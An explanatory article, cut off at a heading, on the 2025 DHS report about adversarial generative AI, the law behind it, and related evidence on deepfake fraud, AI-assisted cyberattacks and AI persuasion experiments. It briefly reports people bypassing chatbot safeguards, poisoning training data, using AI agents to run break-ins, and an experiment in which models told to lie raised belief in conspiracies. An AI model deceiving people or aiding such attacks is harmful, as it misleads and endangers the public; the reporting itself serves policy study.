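# The 2025 US Homeland Security report "Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security"

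## The report and the law behind it

*Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security* is a 99-page report by the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS announced it on January 10, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It covers how foreign governments and other hostile groups could use artificial intelligence to forge images, recordings, video and text, and how to reduce the harm. Everything here about its contents comes from the little press coverage it received, not from the report itself. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, summarized it for the trade site ExecutiveGov and listed its eight main observations by name. Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks* quoted one recommendation and mentioned one case study.

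The Directorate is the research and development arm of DHS. It dates from 2003, had about 445 employees in 2026 and runs laboratories on subjects ranging from animal disease to airport screening. Its head is an under secretary appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In January 2025 that was Dimitri Kusnezov, who led the team that wrote the report, according to Law Street Media. In the fall of 2023 he told a technology forum in Washington that he worried a lot about hostile uses of AI, and that the danger went beyond cyberattacks to undermining democratic institutions, MeriTalk reported.

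### Generative AI and deepfakes

Generative AI refers to AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. The short definition in Nextgov/FCW's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns* (2023) includes the word "rapidly", and speed is much of what concerns security agencies. Systems that write text learn from huge collections of writing to predict which word is likely to come next, then compose by making that prediction repeatedly.

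A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, usually of a real person, that has been made or altered with AI and shows something that did not happen. The word first appeared in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing explains the generative adversarial network, the technique behind many early deepfakes, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator makes counterfeit images or sound, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from genuine examples. The generator adjusts after each round, and training can run for millions of rounds, until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. Most newer image and video generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written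 description.

The adversarial method also shows why detection is hard to automate. Developers can train a generator to avoid the flaws that detection software finds. A Congressional Research Service briefing cites analysts who therefore expect generators and detectors to keep adapting to each other. The briefing also describes what the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney named the "liar's dividend", in which a person caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

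### From the Deepfake Report Act to Section 9004

Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Deepfake Report Act on July 9, 2019, well before the current generation of AI tools, with cosponsors from both parties. In its report on the bill, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that deepfake software was becoming easier to get and use, and that it expected foreign adversaries, "most notably China and Russia", to use it in disinformation campaigns. The committee relied on testimony by the researcher Clint Watts, who foresaw fakes that could soon set off violence, as false WhatsApp messages had already done in India, and a slower loss of faith in democratic institutions.

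Most of the committee's hard evidence concerned older methods. It cited the false advertisements and automated accounts that Russia used around the 2016 and 2018 elections, and acknowledged that this campaign had not needed deepfakes. The case for the bill was therefore largely a forecast, and the bill correspondingly required only that DHS study the technology and report on it. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, expected this work to cost less than $500,000 over 2019 to 2024, or under $100,000 for each of the five reports it counted. That would pay for gathering existing knowledge but hardly for new experiments.

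U.S. Congress' *HR 3600*, the House version, called for a first report within 200 days and another every 18 months. The Senate version called for a first report within a year and another each year after that. In committee, Portman added an end date and narrowed the kinds of forgery under study to those that serve fraud, cause harm or violate federal civil rights. The Congressional Record's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019) shows that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, without debate, on October 24, 2019. The House never acted on it, and the legislative tracking service BillTrack50's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019) lists the bill as dead at the end of 2020.

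In mid-2020, sponsors Portman and Democratic Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had already proposed attaching the bill's text to the annual defense authorization bill, as Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* reported. The text became law on January 1, 2021, as Section 9004 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

Congress changed the bill's wording before enacting it as Section 9004. U.S. Congress' *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), the text that passed the Senate, had no role for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Section 9004 requires DHS to consult the director on detection and countermeasures. It also adds forgeries that harass, coerce or silence vulnerable people. The Senate bill's title referred to a duty to "publish" an annual report, whereas Section 9004 requires DHS to submit one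 to Congress. The report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the section doesn't require DHS to make it public.

### What each report must contain

The full text appears in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws. Each report must cover:

1. the technologies that people use to create or spread forgeries, how these are evolving and how they circulate;
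2. the types of forgery, including those that serve fraud, harassment or coercion or that violate civil rights;
3. how foreign governments and their proxies use forgeries, or could use them, to harm national security;
4. how non-governmental entities in the United States use them or could use them;
5. the uses, dangers and benefits of technology that generates realistic depictions of events that did not occur, including the effects on individuals;
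6. the methods for telling whether such technology produced a piece of content, any rules of thumb that work, and recommendations for handling suspect content and warning users about it;
7. technological countermeasures, both existing and possible;
8. anything else that the Secretary of Homeland Security considers appropriate.

The list allows several kinds of defense. Detection means judging, by eye or with software, whether AI made or altered content. Provenance means records attached to the content that show where it came from and how it changed. Contextual analysis means checking the content against its source, its timing and the surrounding facts, rather than looking for flaws in the file.

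Section 9004 defines digital content forgery technology as the use of emerging technologies, including AI, to "fabricate or manipulate audio, visual, or text content with the intent to mislead." The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), joint guidance from US agencies, applies the word deepfake to any multimedia created or edited with machine learning, whatever the purpose. A museum exhibit that uses AI to recreate Salvador Dalí is therefore a deepfake under the guidance, but it is not a forgery under Section 9004 because the museum is not trying to mislead anyone. Even a perfect detector could not identify a forgery in the legal sense, because it could establish that AI made a picture but not the intent behind it, which depends on who made the picture and why. Because the definition covers only emerging technologies, it may also exclude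 a crude edit made with ordinary software, even if that edit misleads many people.

Before Section 9004, a defense act that President Trump signed on December 20, 2019, had already ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report on deepfakes. *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the act's deepfake provisions. The director had to assess how foreign governments, particularly those of China and Russia, use or could use deepfakes. The director also had to notify the congressional intelligence committees each time there was credible intelligence that a foreign entity was aiming deepfakes at US elections or domestic politics. The act also authorized up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology.

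Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at the same firm, told reporters in 2020 that the Deepfake Report Act was broader. He considered its coverage of text notable because machine-written text can distort discussion on social media or flood the public comment periods in which agencies collect views on proposed rules. But the 2019 act also covered "machine-generated text", so this is not a difference between the two laws. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3369a*, an annotated copy of the provision, explains the term as text that machine learning produces to look like human writing.

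The 2019 act requires the government to study the conduct of foreign powers. Section 9004 also covers non-governmental entities inside the United States and harm to individuals, so it includes swindlers and stalkers as well as foreign intelligence services. Ferraro's examples, which Defense One quoted, included insurance fraud and falsified court evidence, neither of which requires foreign involvement.

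### Whether the 2025 report belongs to the series

Neither press account of the 2025 report mentions Section 9004, so the connection between the two is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Edwards describes a study of the technologies used to develop and propagate "digital content forgeries", which is the law's own term, and of how foreign governments and nongovernmental organizations can weaponize them. These topics closely match the law's list. The law makes the Under Secretary for Science and Technology responsible for the reports, and that official led the authors. The timing also fits, since the fourth annual report was due on January 1, 2025, nine days before the announcement. However, some of the report's eight observations concern matters the law doesn't name, such as AI hardware and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The law's catch-all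 item would allow for these.

If the report does belong to the series, it should have had three predecessors. The House Committee on Homeland Security lists the official letters and reports it receives from the executive branch, and those lists show none. The list in *House Report 117-691*, with entries from February 2021 to November 2022, includes a report on critical infrastructure under Section 9002 of the same defense act, but none under Section 9004. The list in *House Report 118-967*, with entries from June 2023 to July 2024, has none under Section 9004 either. This is weak evidence that DHS missed its deadlines, because a report sent to the Senate or to another House committee would not appear there. It is also unclear how many reports Congress should expect in all. The law requires one within a year of enactment and then one annually "for 5 years", which on a literal reading makes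 six, the last due at the start of 2027. The Congressional Budget Office read the same words in the 2019 bill as requiring five.

### Federal policy since the report

DHS also wrote about AI because of a broad executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which led to several federal studies. One was a DHS report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which reached the White House in April 2024, according to *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (Axios, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ten days after DHS announced its report on generative AI. The revocation did not affect Section 9004, because a president cannot repeal a statute.

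The new administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, still addresses deepfakes. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detection tools into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark, according to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*.

Congress has concentrated on harm to identifiable people, which is only part of what the DHS report covers. The case study that Law Street Media mentions is a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly shook the stock market in 2023. A right over one's own face or voice would do little against a picture of a burning building, and investigators never found who made the photograph.

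The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would add a right to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent for $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Section 9004, by contrast, tests for intent to mislead. The bill's approach is sensible because the image can injure the person shown even if nobody believes it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to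 an earlier version in 2024 because platforms acting in good faith could face a flood of lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group that supports the bill, answers that it targets the people who make and spread the images, not the platforms that carry them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton urged the House to take up the bill at a news conference on November 17, 2026 (photographed by Williams, 2026, in *Capitol Lens*). As of December 2, the House had not voted.

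The NO FAKES Act would go further by giving everyone an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes this as the first such federal right over AI replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would have to take down unauthorized deepfakes, with penalties of up to $750,000 per work for those that make no good-faith effort. The bill would also ban products designed mainly to create such deepfakes. News, documentary and parody are exempt. Even so, senators from both parties raised concerns about free speech, and the industry group NetChoice argued that such large penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material. YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA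 support the bill.

In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine NO FAKES with child-safety rules and override some state AI laws. The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

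## What the report covers, and how it compares with other official assessments

According to Edwards, the report covers forgery technology, its hostile uses, the risks that AI-generated fake media pose to homeland security missions, and ways to reduce those risks.

DHS's missions range from border control and immigration to disaster relief and cybersecurity, and neither press account specifies which ones the report covers. Kusnezov gave two examples of the risks at the Washington technology forum in October 2023, fifteen months before the report came out. According to MeriTalk, he said immigration officers might not know whether the person they are interviewing is real. He said emergency call centers could also face a flood of fake requests for SWAT teams, in which an automated voice claims to be hiding from a gunman in an elementary school and answers the dispatcher's questions in real time.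 He added that such calls travel over the internet and can't be traced. Both examples involve deceiving officials who have to act, rather than the public. It is unknown whether the report includes either one.

The report's one known case study, the fake Pentagon photograph, dates from May 22, 2023. Law Street Media reported that it spread through millions of Twitter accounts and that the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge amplified it. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated but took no action. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the fall in share prices as meaningful but the eventual harm as nominal. The incident is a good example of how fast a fake can spread but a weaker one of adversarial use, since RT's part in spreading the picture doesn't show that a foreign government made it.

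### The eight observations

The report sets out eight "technical observations and considerations". Edwards describes only one of them, multipronged mitigation approaches.

The table compares the names with the topics listed in Section 9004. This sorting comes from neither DHS nor the press. It relies on the names alone, so some placements are uncertain.

| Observation | Relation to Section 9004 |
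|---|---|
| Convenience and security | Probably within the law's list, which includes the benefits and dangers of the technology |
| Multipronged mitigation approaches | Within the list, under detection methods and countermeasures |
| Threats of tomorrow | Probably within the list, which includes how the technologies are evolving and how adversaries could use them |
| AI software | Within the list, under technologies that create forgeries |
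| AI hardware and the AI race | Beyond the list |
| Technical intelligence | Probably beyond the list |
| Artificial general intelligence milestones | Beyond the list |
| Whole of government responses | Beyond the list, which covers technological countermeasures but not how agencies divide the work |

"Technical intelligence" is the hardest to categorize. In military usage, it means intelligence about foreign equipment and weapons, but the report may use the term differently.

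Edwards reports that the authors saw a need for "other methods" to stop deepfakes from spreading, but does not say what they are. The authors also saw a role for human training and automated contextual analysis tools in detecting deepfakes. In the Pentagon case, such a tool might have checked whether anyone had called the fire department or posted a second photograph from another angle. This kind of check should still work as image generators improve, but it needs independent facts about the event, which can take time to arrive.

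### Threat assessments as evidence

Four other official documents cover some of the same ground, and DHS wrote three of them:

- an analysis of threats to the 2024 election, dated May 17, 2024;
- a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which DHS made public in June 2024;
- the department's annual threat assessment for 2025, which came out on October 2, 2024, according to Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*;
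- a report by the House Committee on Homeland Security, which its chairman, the New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, announced in September 2026.

Documents like these show what agencies expect and what they think the country should prepare for. Their expectations are worth taking seriously because agencies can draw on intelligence that the public never sees. But a statement that adversaries "could" use a tool is true however rarely they use it, and the press accounts of these four documents contain no count of attacks or estimate of losses. Agreement among the documents also counts for less because three come from the Department of Homeland Security and probably share some sources.

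Better statistics were hard to find when DHS released its report. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence published the same month, stated that anecdotes of harm from AI-generated fakes were common but that reliable figures on their frequency and impact were lacking. It cited new evidence of a significant increase in deepfake content online, but that increase doesn't show how many people the fakes deceive or harm.

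### Elections and influence campaigns

The election analysis is the closest of the four in subject to the report on generative AI. ABC News obtained the document, and Margolin and Pezenik (2024) described it in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence*. DHS judged that generative AI "likely" gave both domestic and foreign actors better opportunities to interfere. They could use altered pictures or recordings to claim that a polling station had closed or that voting hours had changed, or try to overwhelm election staff. A well-timed fake could also provoke violence against candidates or election sites. DHS considered timing potentially as important as content, because a fake can do its damage before officials have time to expose it.

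DHS based this partly on a robocall from four months earlier. On the eve of the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, what sounded like President Biden's voice urged people to "save your vote" for November. The call was the only AI-made item that Margolin and Pezenik reported from the analysis. DHS also listed hacking followed by leaks, online disinformation and threats of attack, none of which requires generative AI. The robocall proved that the method was practical, but not how many people stayed home because of it or how often anyone would try it again.

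The threat assessment for 2025 concentrated on foreign governments. MeriTalk reported that DHS expected China and Russia to keep using generative AI to widen the reach of influence campaigns aimed at Americans, because the technology reduces the skill needed and makes it easier to tailor credible messages to many audiences. DHS also expected foreign terrorist groups and domestic violent extremists to use it for operations, messaging and recruitment.

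Here DHS could cite past incidents as well as expectations. According to Daily Sabah's account of the assessment, Russian actors had used generative AI to build websites imitating American news outlets. Iranian actors had posed as activists online to encourage protests over Gaza, but the account doesn't mention AI in that case. The Russian websites are a firmer basis than the Senate committee had in 2019, but they are little evidence of effect, since a convincing website may have few readers.

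DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023), the previous edition, describes hostile states' use of AI both as present conduct and as a forecast. It says these states "are using AI" to make their campaigns more believable. A passage that Industrial Cyber quoted from the same edition is more cautious, saying that cyber and AI tools "probably will help" these states by making synthetic text, images and audio cheaper and better. Read separately, the two passages give different impressions of how much DHS knew.

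### Cyberattacks

In the 2025 assessment, DHS expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, their tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses, and their social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The main gain it described was that AI reduces the time and resources needed to write phishing emails or scan networks for weaknesses. It suggested that defenders automate more of their work in response.

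DHS also reported that people had already bypassed the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving out dangerous information, such as bomb-making instructions. Others had tampered with open-source data used to train AI models, which could make a model's answers biased or wrong. Neither involves a forged picture or voice, so the annual assessment covers a wider range of AI misuse than Section 9004, which is about forgeries.

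The House committee's 103-page report, which Targeted News Service dates to September 10, 2026, reviewed national security 25 years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Newsday reporter Billy House (2026) quoted its main judgments on AI in *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*. The committee wrote that AI had made it easier for "unsophisticated threat actors" to carry out complex attacks that once took far more resources and planning. It also expected the line to "continue to narrow" between a tool that helps an attacker and a system that performs much of the attack by itself. This was a larger change than DHS had described two years earlier, when it wrote about better tools for hackers. The committee acknowledged that AI also helps defenders, for example by picking out suspicious activity in large amounts of data.

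The committee's basis for these judgments is less clear. Its report recounts cyber campaigns by foreign states and others, some of whom went undetected inside networks for long periods, but the Newsday article doesn't connect those campaigns to AI or give the evidence for the statements about unskilled attackers. The House Intelligence Committee described how it carried out a separate review for the same anniversary. It held classified and unclassified briefings, two public hearings with expert witnesses and a roundtable with victims' families, though readers can't check what it heard in the classified briefings.

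### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The 2024 weapons report has the least to do with forgery. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it. DHS released excerpts on April 29, 2024, and the full document on June 24. Its central judgment was that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by improving hostile actors' ability to plan and carry out attacks with these weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, was firmer in an interview with GZERO Media, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors", including malign ones.

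According to press accounts, the report bases its argument on what the technology can do, not on attacks that had taken place. AI models help scientists design new molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body, and they can give the same help to someone who wants to cause harm. But DHS also found that some of the chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates, invented facts or relied on questionable data, Axios reported. DHS expected these models to become more accurate with further development, so this part of its assessment, which describes the models of early 2024, was always likely to become outdated.

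DHS saw AI as only part of the danger. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* notes that DHS considered AI together with the limits of US biological and chemical security rules. On that view, the government could lower the risk by strengthening those rules, whatever happens to the AI models. According to MeriTalk, DHS's recommendations included sharing threat information with state and local authorities, educating policymakers and scientists about the technology, and guarding against leaks and reverse engineering. DHS also called for AI tools that could help trace an attack to its source.

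### Government readiness

The one recommendation that the press quoted from the report is that officials across agencies "need to define respective roles" in case a foreign adversary launches an attack with generative AI in real time. This fits the observation called "whole of government responses", though Law Street Media doesn't say where in the report the recommendation appears. The site's founder, John Jenkins, read it as an admission that "there is no plan". That goes further than the quotation, because agencies could have their own plans without having agreed who leads.

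Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, had sounded more confident eight months earlier. She told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the government had "never been better prepared" for threats to an election, partly because of what it learned from 2016. The two statements are compatible because Haines was comparing the government with its own past and speaking about elections, where agencies had years of practice. A fake explosion or a forged emergency order could fall to several agencies at once, and they may have only minutes to decide which of them should tell the public it is false.

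John Cohen, a former intelligence chief at DHS, told ABC News in 2024 that state and local officials needed plans too, so that they could correct a fake immediately through sources that people already trust. After DHS released its report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a paper on generative AI that still listed what actions are needed against malicious use among the questions for policymakers.

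Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's top Democrat, responded to the Garbarino report by saying that the Trump administration was cutting staff and programs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and essential services. He said the administration's budget plan for fiscal year 2027 would cut another 900 positions. He criticized the state of the country's defenses but did not dispute the committee's account of what AI can do.

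## Evidence on the threats: incidents, loss figures and experiments

### Case reports

Case reports show that attacks using AI can succeed, but not how often they do. The best-known deepfake fraud came to light in early 2024, when the British engineering firm Arup reported that criminals had deceived an employee on a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and others. The employee sent the equivalent of $25.6 million in fifteen transfers for a supposed secret project. Ferraro (2026) recounted the case to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*. Ferraro, the lawyer who commented on the Deepfake Report Act in 2020, advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on cybersecurity and new technology from 2023 to 2025.

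Much of the Arup fraud followed an old method, in which criminals pose as executives, usually by email, and order secret payments. AI added faces and voices, so what the employee saw and heard seemed to confirm the story. A person still had to send the money, and fifteen transfers went through, which suggests that nobody checked the order with the real executive through a separate channel.

Similar scams had targeted private individuals earlier. The first case Ferraro knows of dates from February 2020, when a Pennsylvania attorney heard what he took for his son's voice asking for $9,000 in bail money. He nearly sent the money before his real son called. The only evidence that AI cloned the voice is the father's belief, and many such reports have the same weakness. Still, deepfake fraud was on record well before DHS released its report in January 2025.

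The two main cyberattack cases are more recent. *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026 by the congressional auditor GAO, describes both, based on industry reporting. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to carry out a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. AI made up for the attacker's lack of skill and extended the attack's reach, but the attack exploited ordinary weaknesses.

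In June 2026 investigators found that attackers had set up test environments for making malware harder to detect. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, searched security research for new techniques, tried them against different security products and reported the results. This automated slow, repetitive work that would otherwise need skilled people. GAO lists the case as an attack, but its summary mentions only test environments and no victim, so the case is better evidence of preparation than of damage.

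### Fraud losses

Ferraro also gave the senators several figures for the scale of fraud. Most come from companies that sell protection or advice.

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| More than $200 million lost to deepfake fraud in the first quarter of 2025 | Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection |
| US fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, with generative AI as the driver | A 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte |
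| 26% of UK residents received a call with a cloned voice within 12 months | A late-2024 survey by Hiya, which sells call-screening services |
| $12.5 billion lost to all kinds of consumer fraud in 2024 | Reports from consumers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

Resemble AI's figure is the only one meant to cover all losses from deepfakes. At the same pace, losses would reach about $800 million in a year, or roughly 6% of the FTC's total for all consumer fraud in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different countries and victims, and many victims never report a fraud. Still, it suggests deepfakes accounted for a small share of fraud in early 2025. Arup's loss equals about an eighth of Resemble AI's quarterly total, so a few large cases could change the figure a lot from one quarter to the next.

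Deloitte's $40 billion forecast almost certainly covers fraud in general rather than deepfake fraud alone. The FTC's total rose by 25% in 2024, which implies that consumers reported about $10 billion in losses to all fraud in 2023. Deloitte's starting figure for that year is higher. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Ferraro cites a rate of 32% a year, which would produce about $37 billion by 2027.

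In Hiya's survey, 35% of the people who said they had received a cloned-voice call said they had lost money. Combined with the share who reported such a call, this implies that about 9% of UK residents, or several million people, lost money to cloned voices in a single year, which seems too high. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was fake. Some probably counted ordinary scam calls, and others may have missed a good clone, so the survey could be wrong in either direction.

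The FTC, which has no commercial interest in a high number, reports that consumers lost $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, more than to any other type of fraud. Its data do not separate out scams that used deepfakes, so they do not show how much of that loss involved AI. A British advertising regulator found that scam advertisements showing famous people made up the "vast majority" of the cases it sent to online platforms in 2024, but this group includes pictures altered without AI.

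Officials and reporters have continued to find new examples. In April 2025 the attorney general of the District of Columbia warned of "a disturbing upward trend" in callers who use AI to impersonate relatives, businesses or officials. In July 2026 *The New York Times* reported on hundreds of AI-generated doctors and healers promoting supplements on social media, apparently aimed at older women. The cases and the commercial figures both indicate that deepfake fraud is a continuing problem, but how fast it has grown since January 2025 is unknown.

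### British and FBI warnings about cyberattacks

Government warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks became much more definite in the fall of 2026. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. AI was already helping software makers find and fix far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

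Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement, which it also made after September. Incident reports may have reached the NCSC late, or the agency may have been measuring different things. Neither article gives the number of attacks.

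The attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Developers originally made them so that organizations could test their own defenses. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster and more thoroughly than human attackers without them, and cost little to run. But it wrote that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker "no new capability". In its view, good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

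The programs also generate a lot of traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now. Investigators can recognize an automated attack more easily than a quieter one in which a person used a chatbot for help, so some of the rise in the statistics could reflect better recognition.

The FBI published more detail about one such program, Artex, in a November alert that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted. The FBI said the attacks had been happening since at least August 2026 and had targeted finance, government, energy, health care and other sectors. People with minimal technical skill could use Artex against several targets at once. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours.

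The alert also described actual harm. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In another campaign, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. That count shows how widely people had installed the program, but doesn't measure how many had used it in an attack.

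The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning from December 5, extended the concern from Artex to similar programs. It reported campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explained that the FBI now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order from the Trump administration, so the title does not mean that the attackers have AI with superhuman abilities. The FBI did not name the targeted agencies or announce any arrests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and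 infrastructure operators.

Of the threats that DHS described, AI-assisted hacking has gone furthest from prediction to documented incidents since January 2025. In its threat assessment for 2025, the department expected AI to improve hackers' tools incrementally, but programs that carry out most stages of a break-in are a larger change. DHS was more accurate about the methods, because the case reports and the British warning both describe attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and with less skill. The agencies have not published a count of attacks that would show how large the increase is.

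### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can measure AI's capabilities before anyone reports harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that four widely used public AI platforms could produce information useful to a malicious person despite their safeguards. Most of the relevant experiments, however, concern persuasion, the aim of the influence campaigns that DHS expected.

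*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

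| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

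AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A propagandist can therefore benefit from making many claims without checking that they are true.

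The fourth experiment tested behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

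AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards offer less protection against a foreign government that runs its own model.

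In all these experiments, participants had agreed to hold a conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported a field experiment that comes closer to ordinary use. He and his coauthors randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
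- another used an unmodified chatbot;
- a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary between people), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

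Kalla and his coauthors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Kalla also worked on survey experiments that found strong effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported two such experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The field experiment is also limited because it tested only one economic policy, and a chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had more effect, although users might also have noticed. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close election if a very popular chatbot produced it, but a foreign government would first need control over that chatbot.

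### Persuasion in real campaigns

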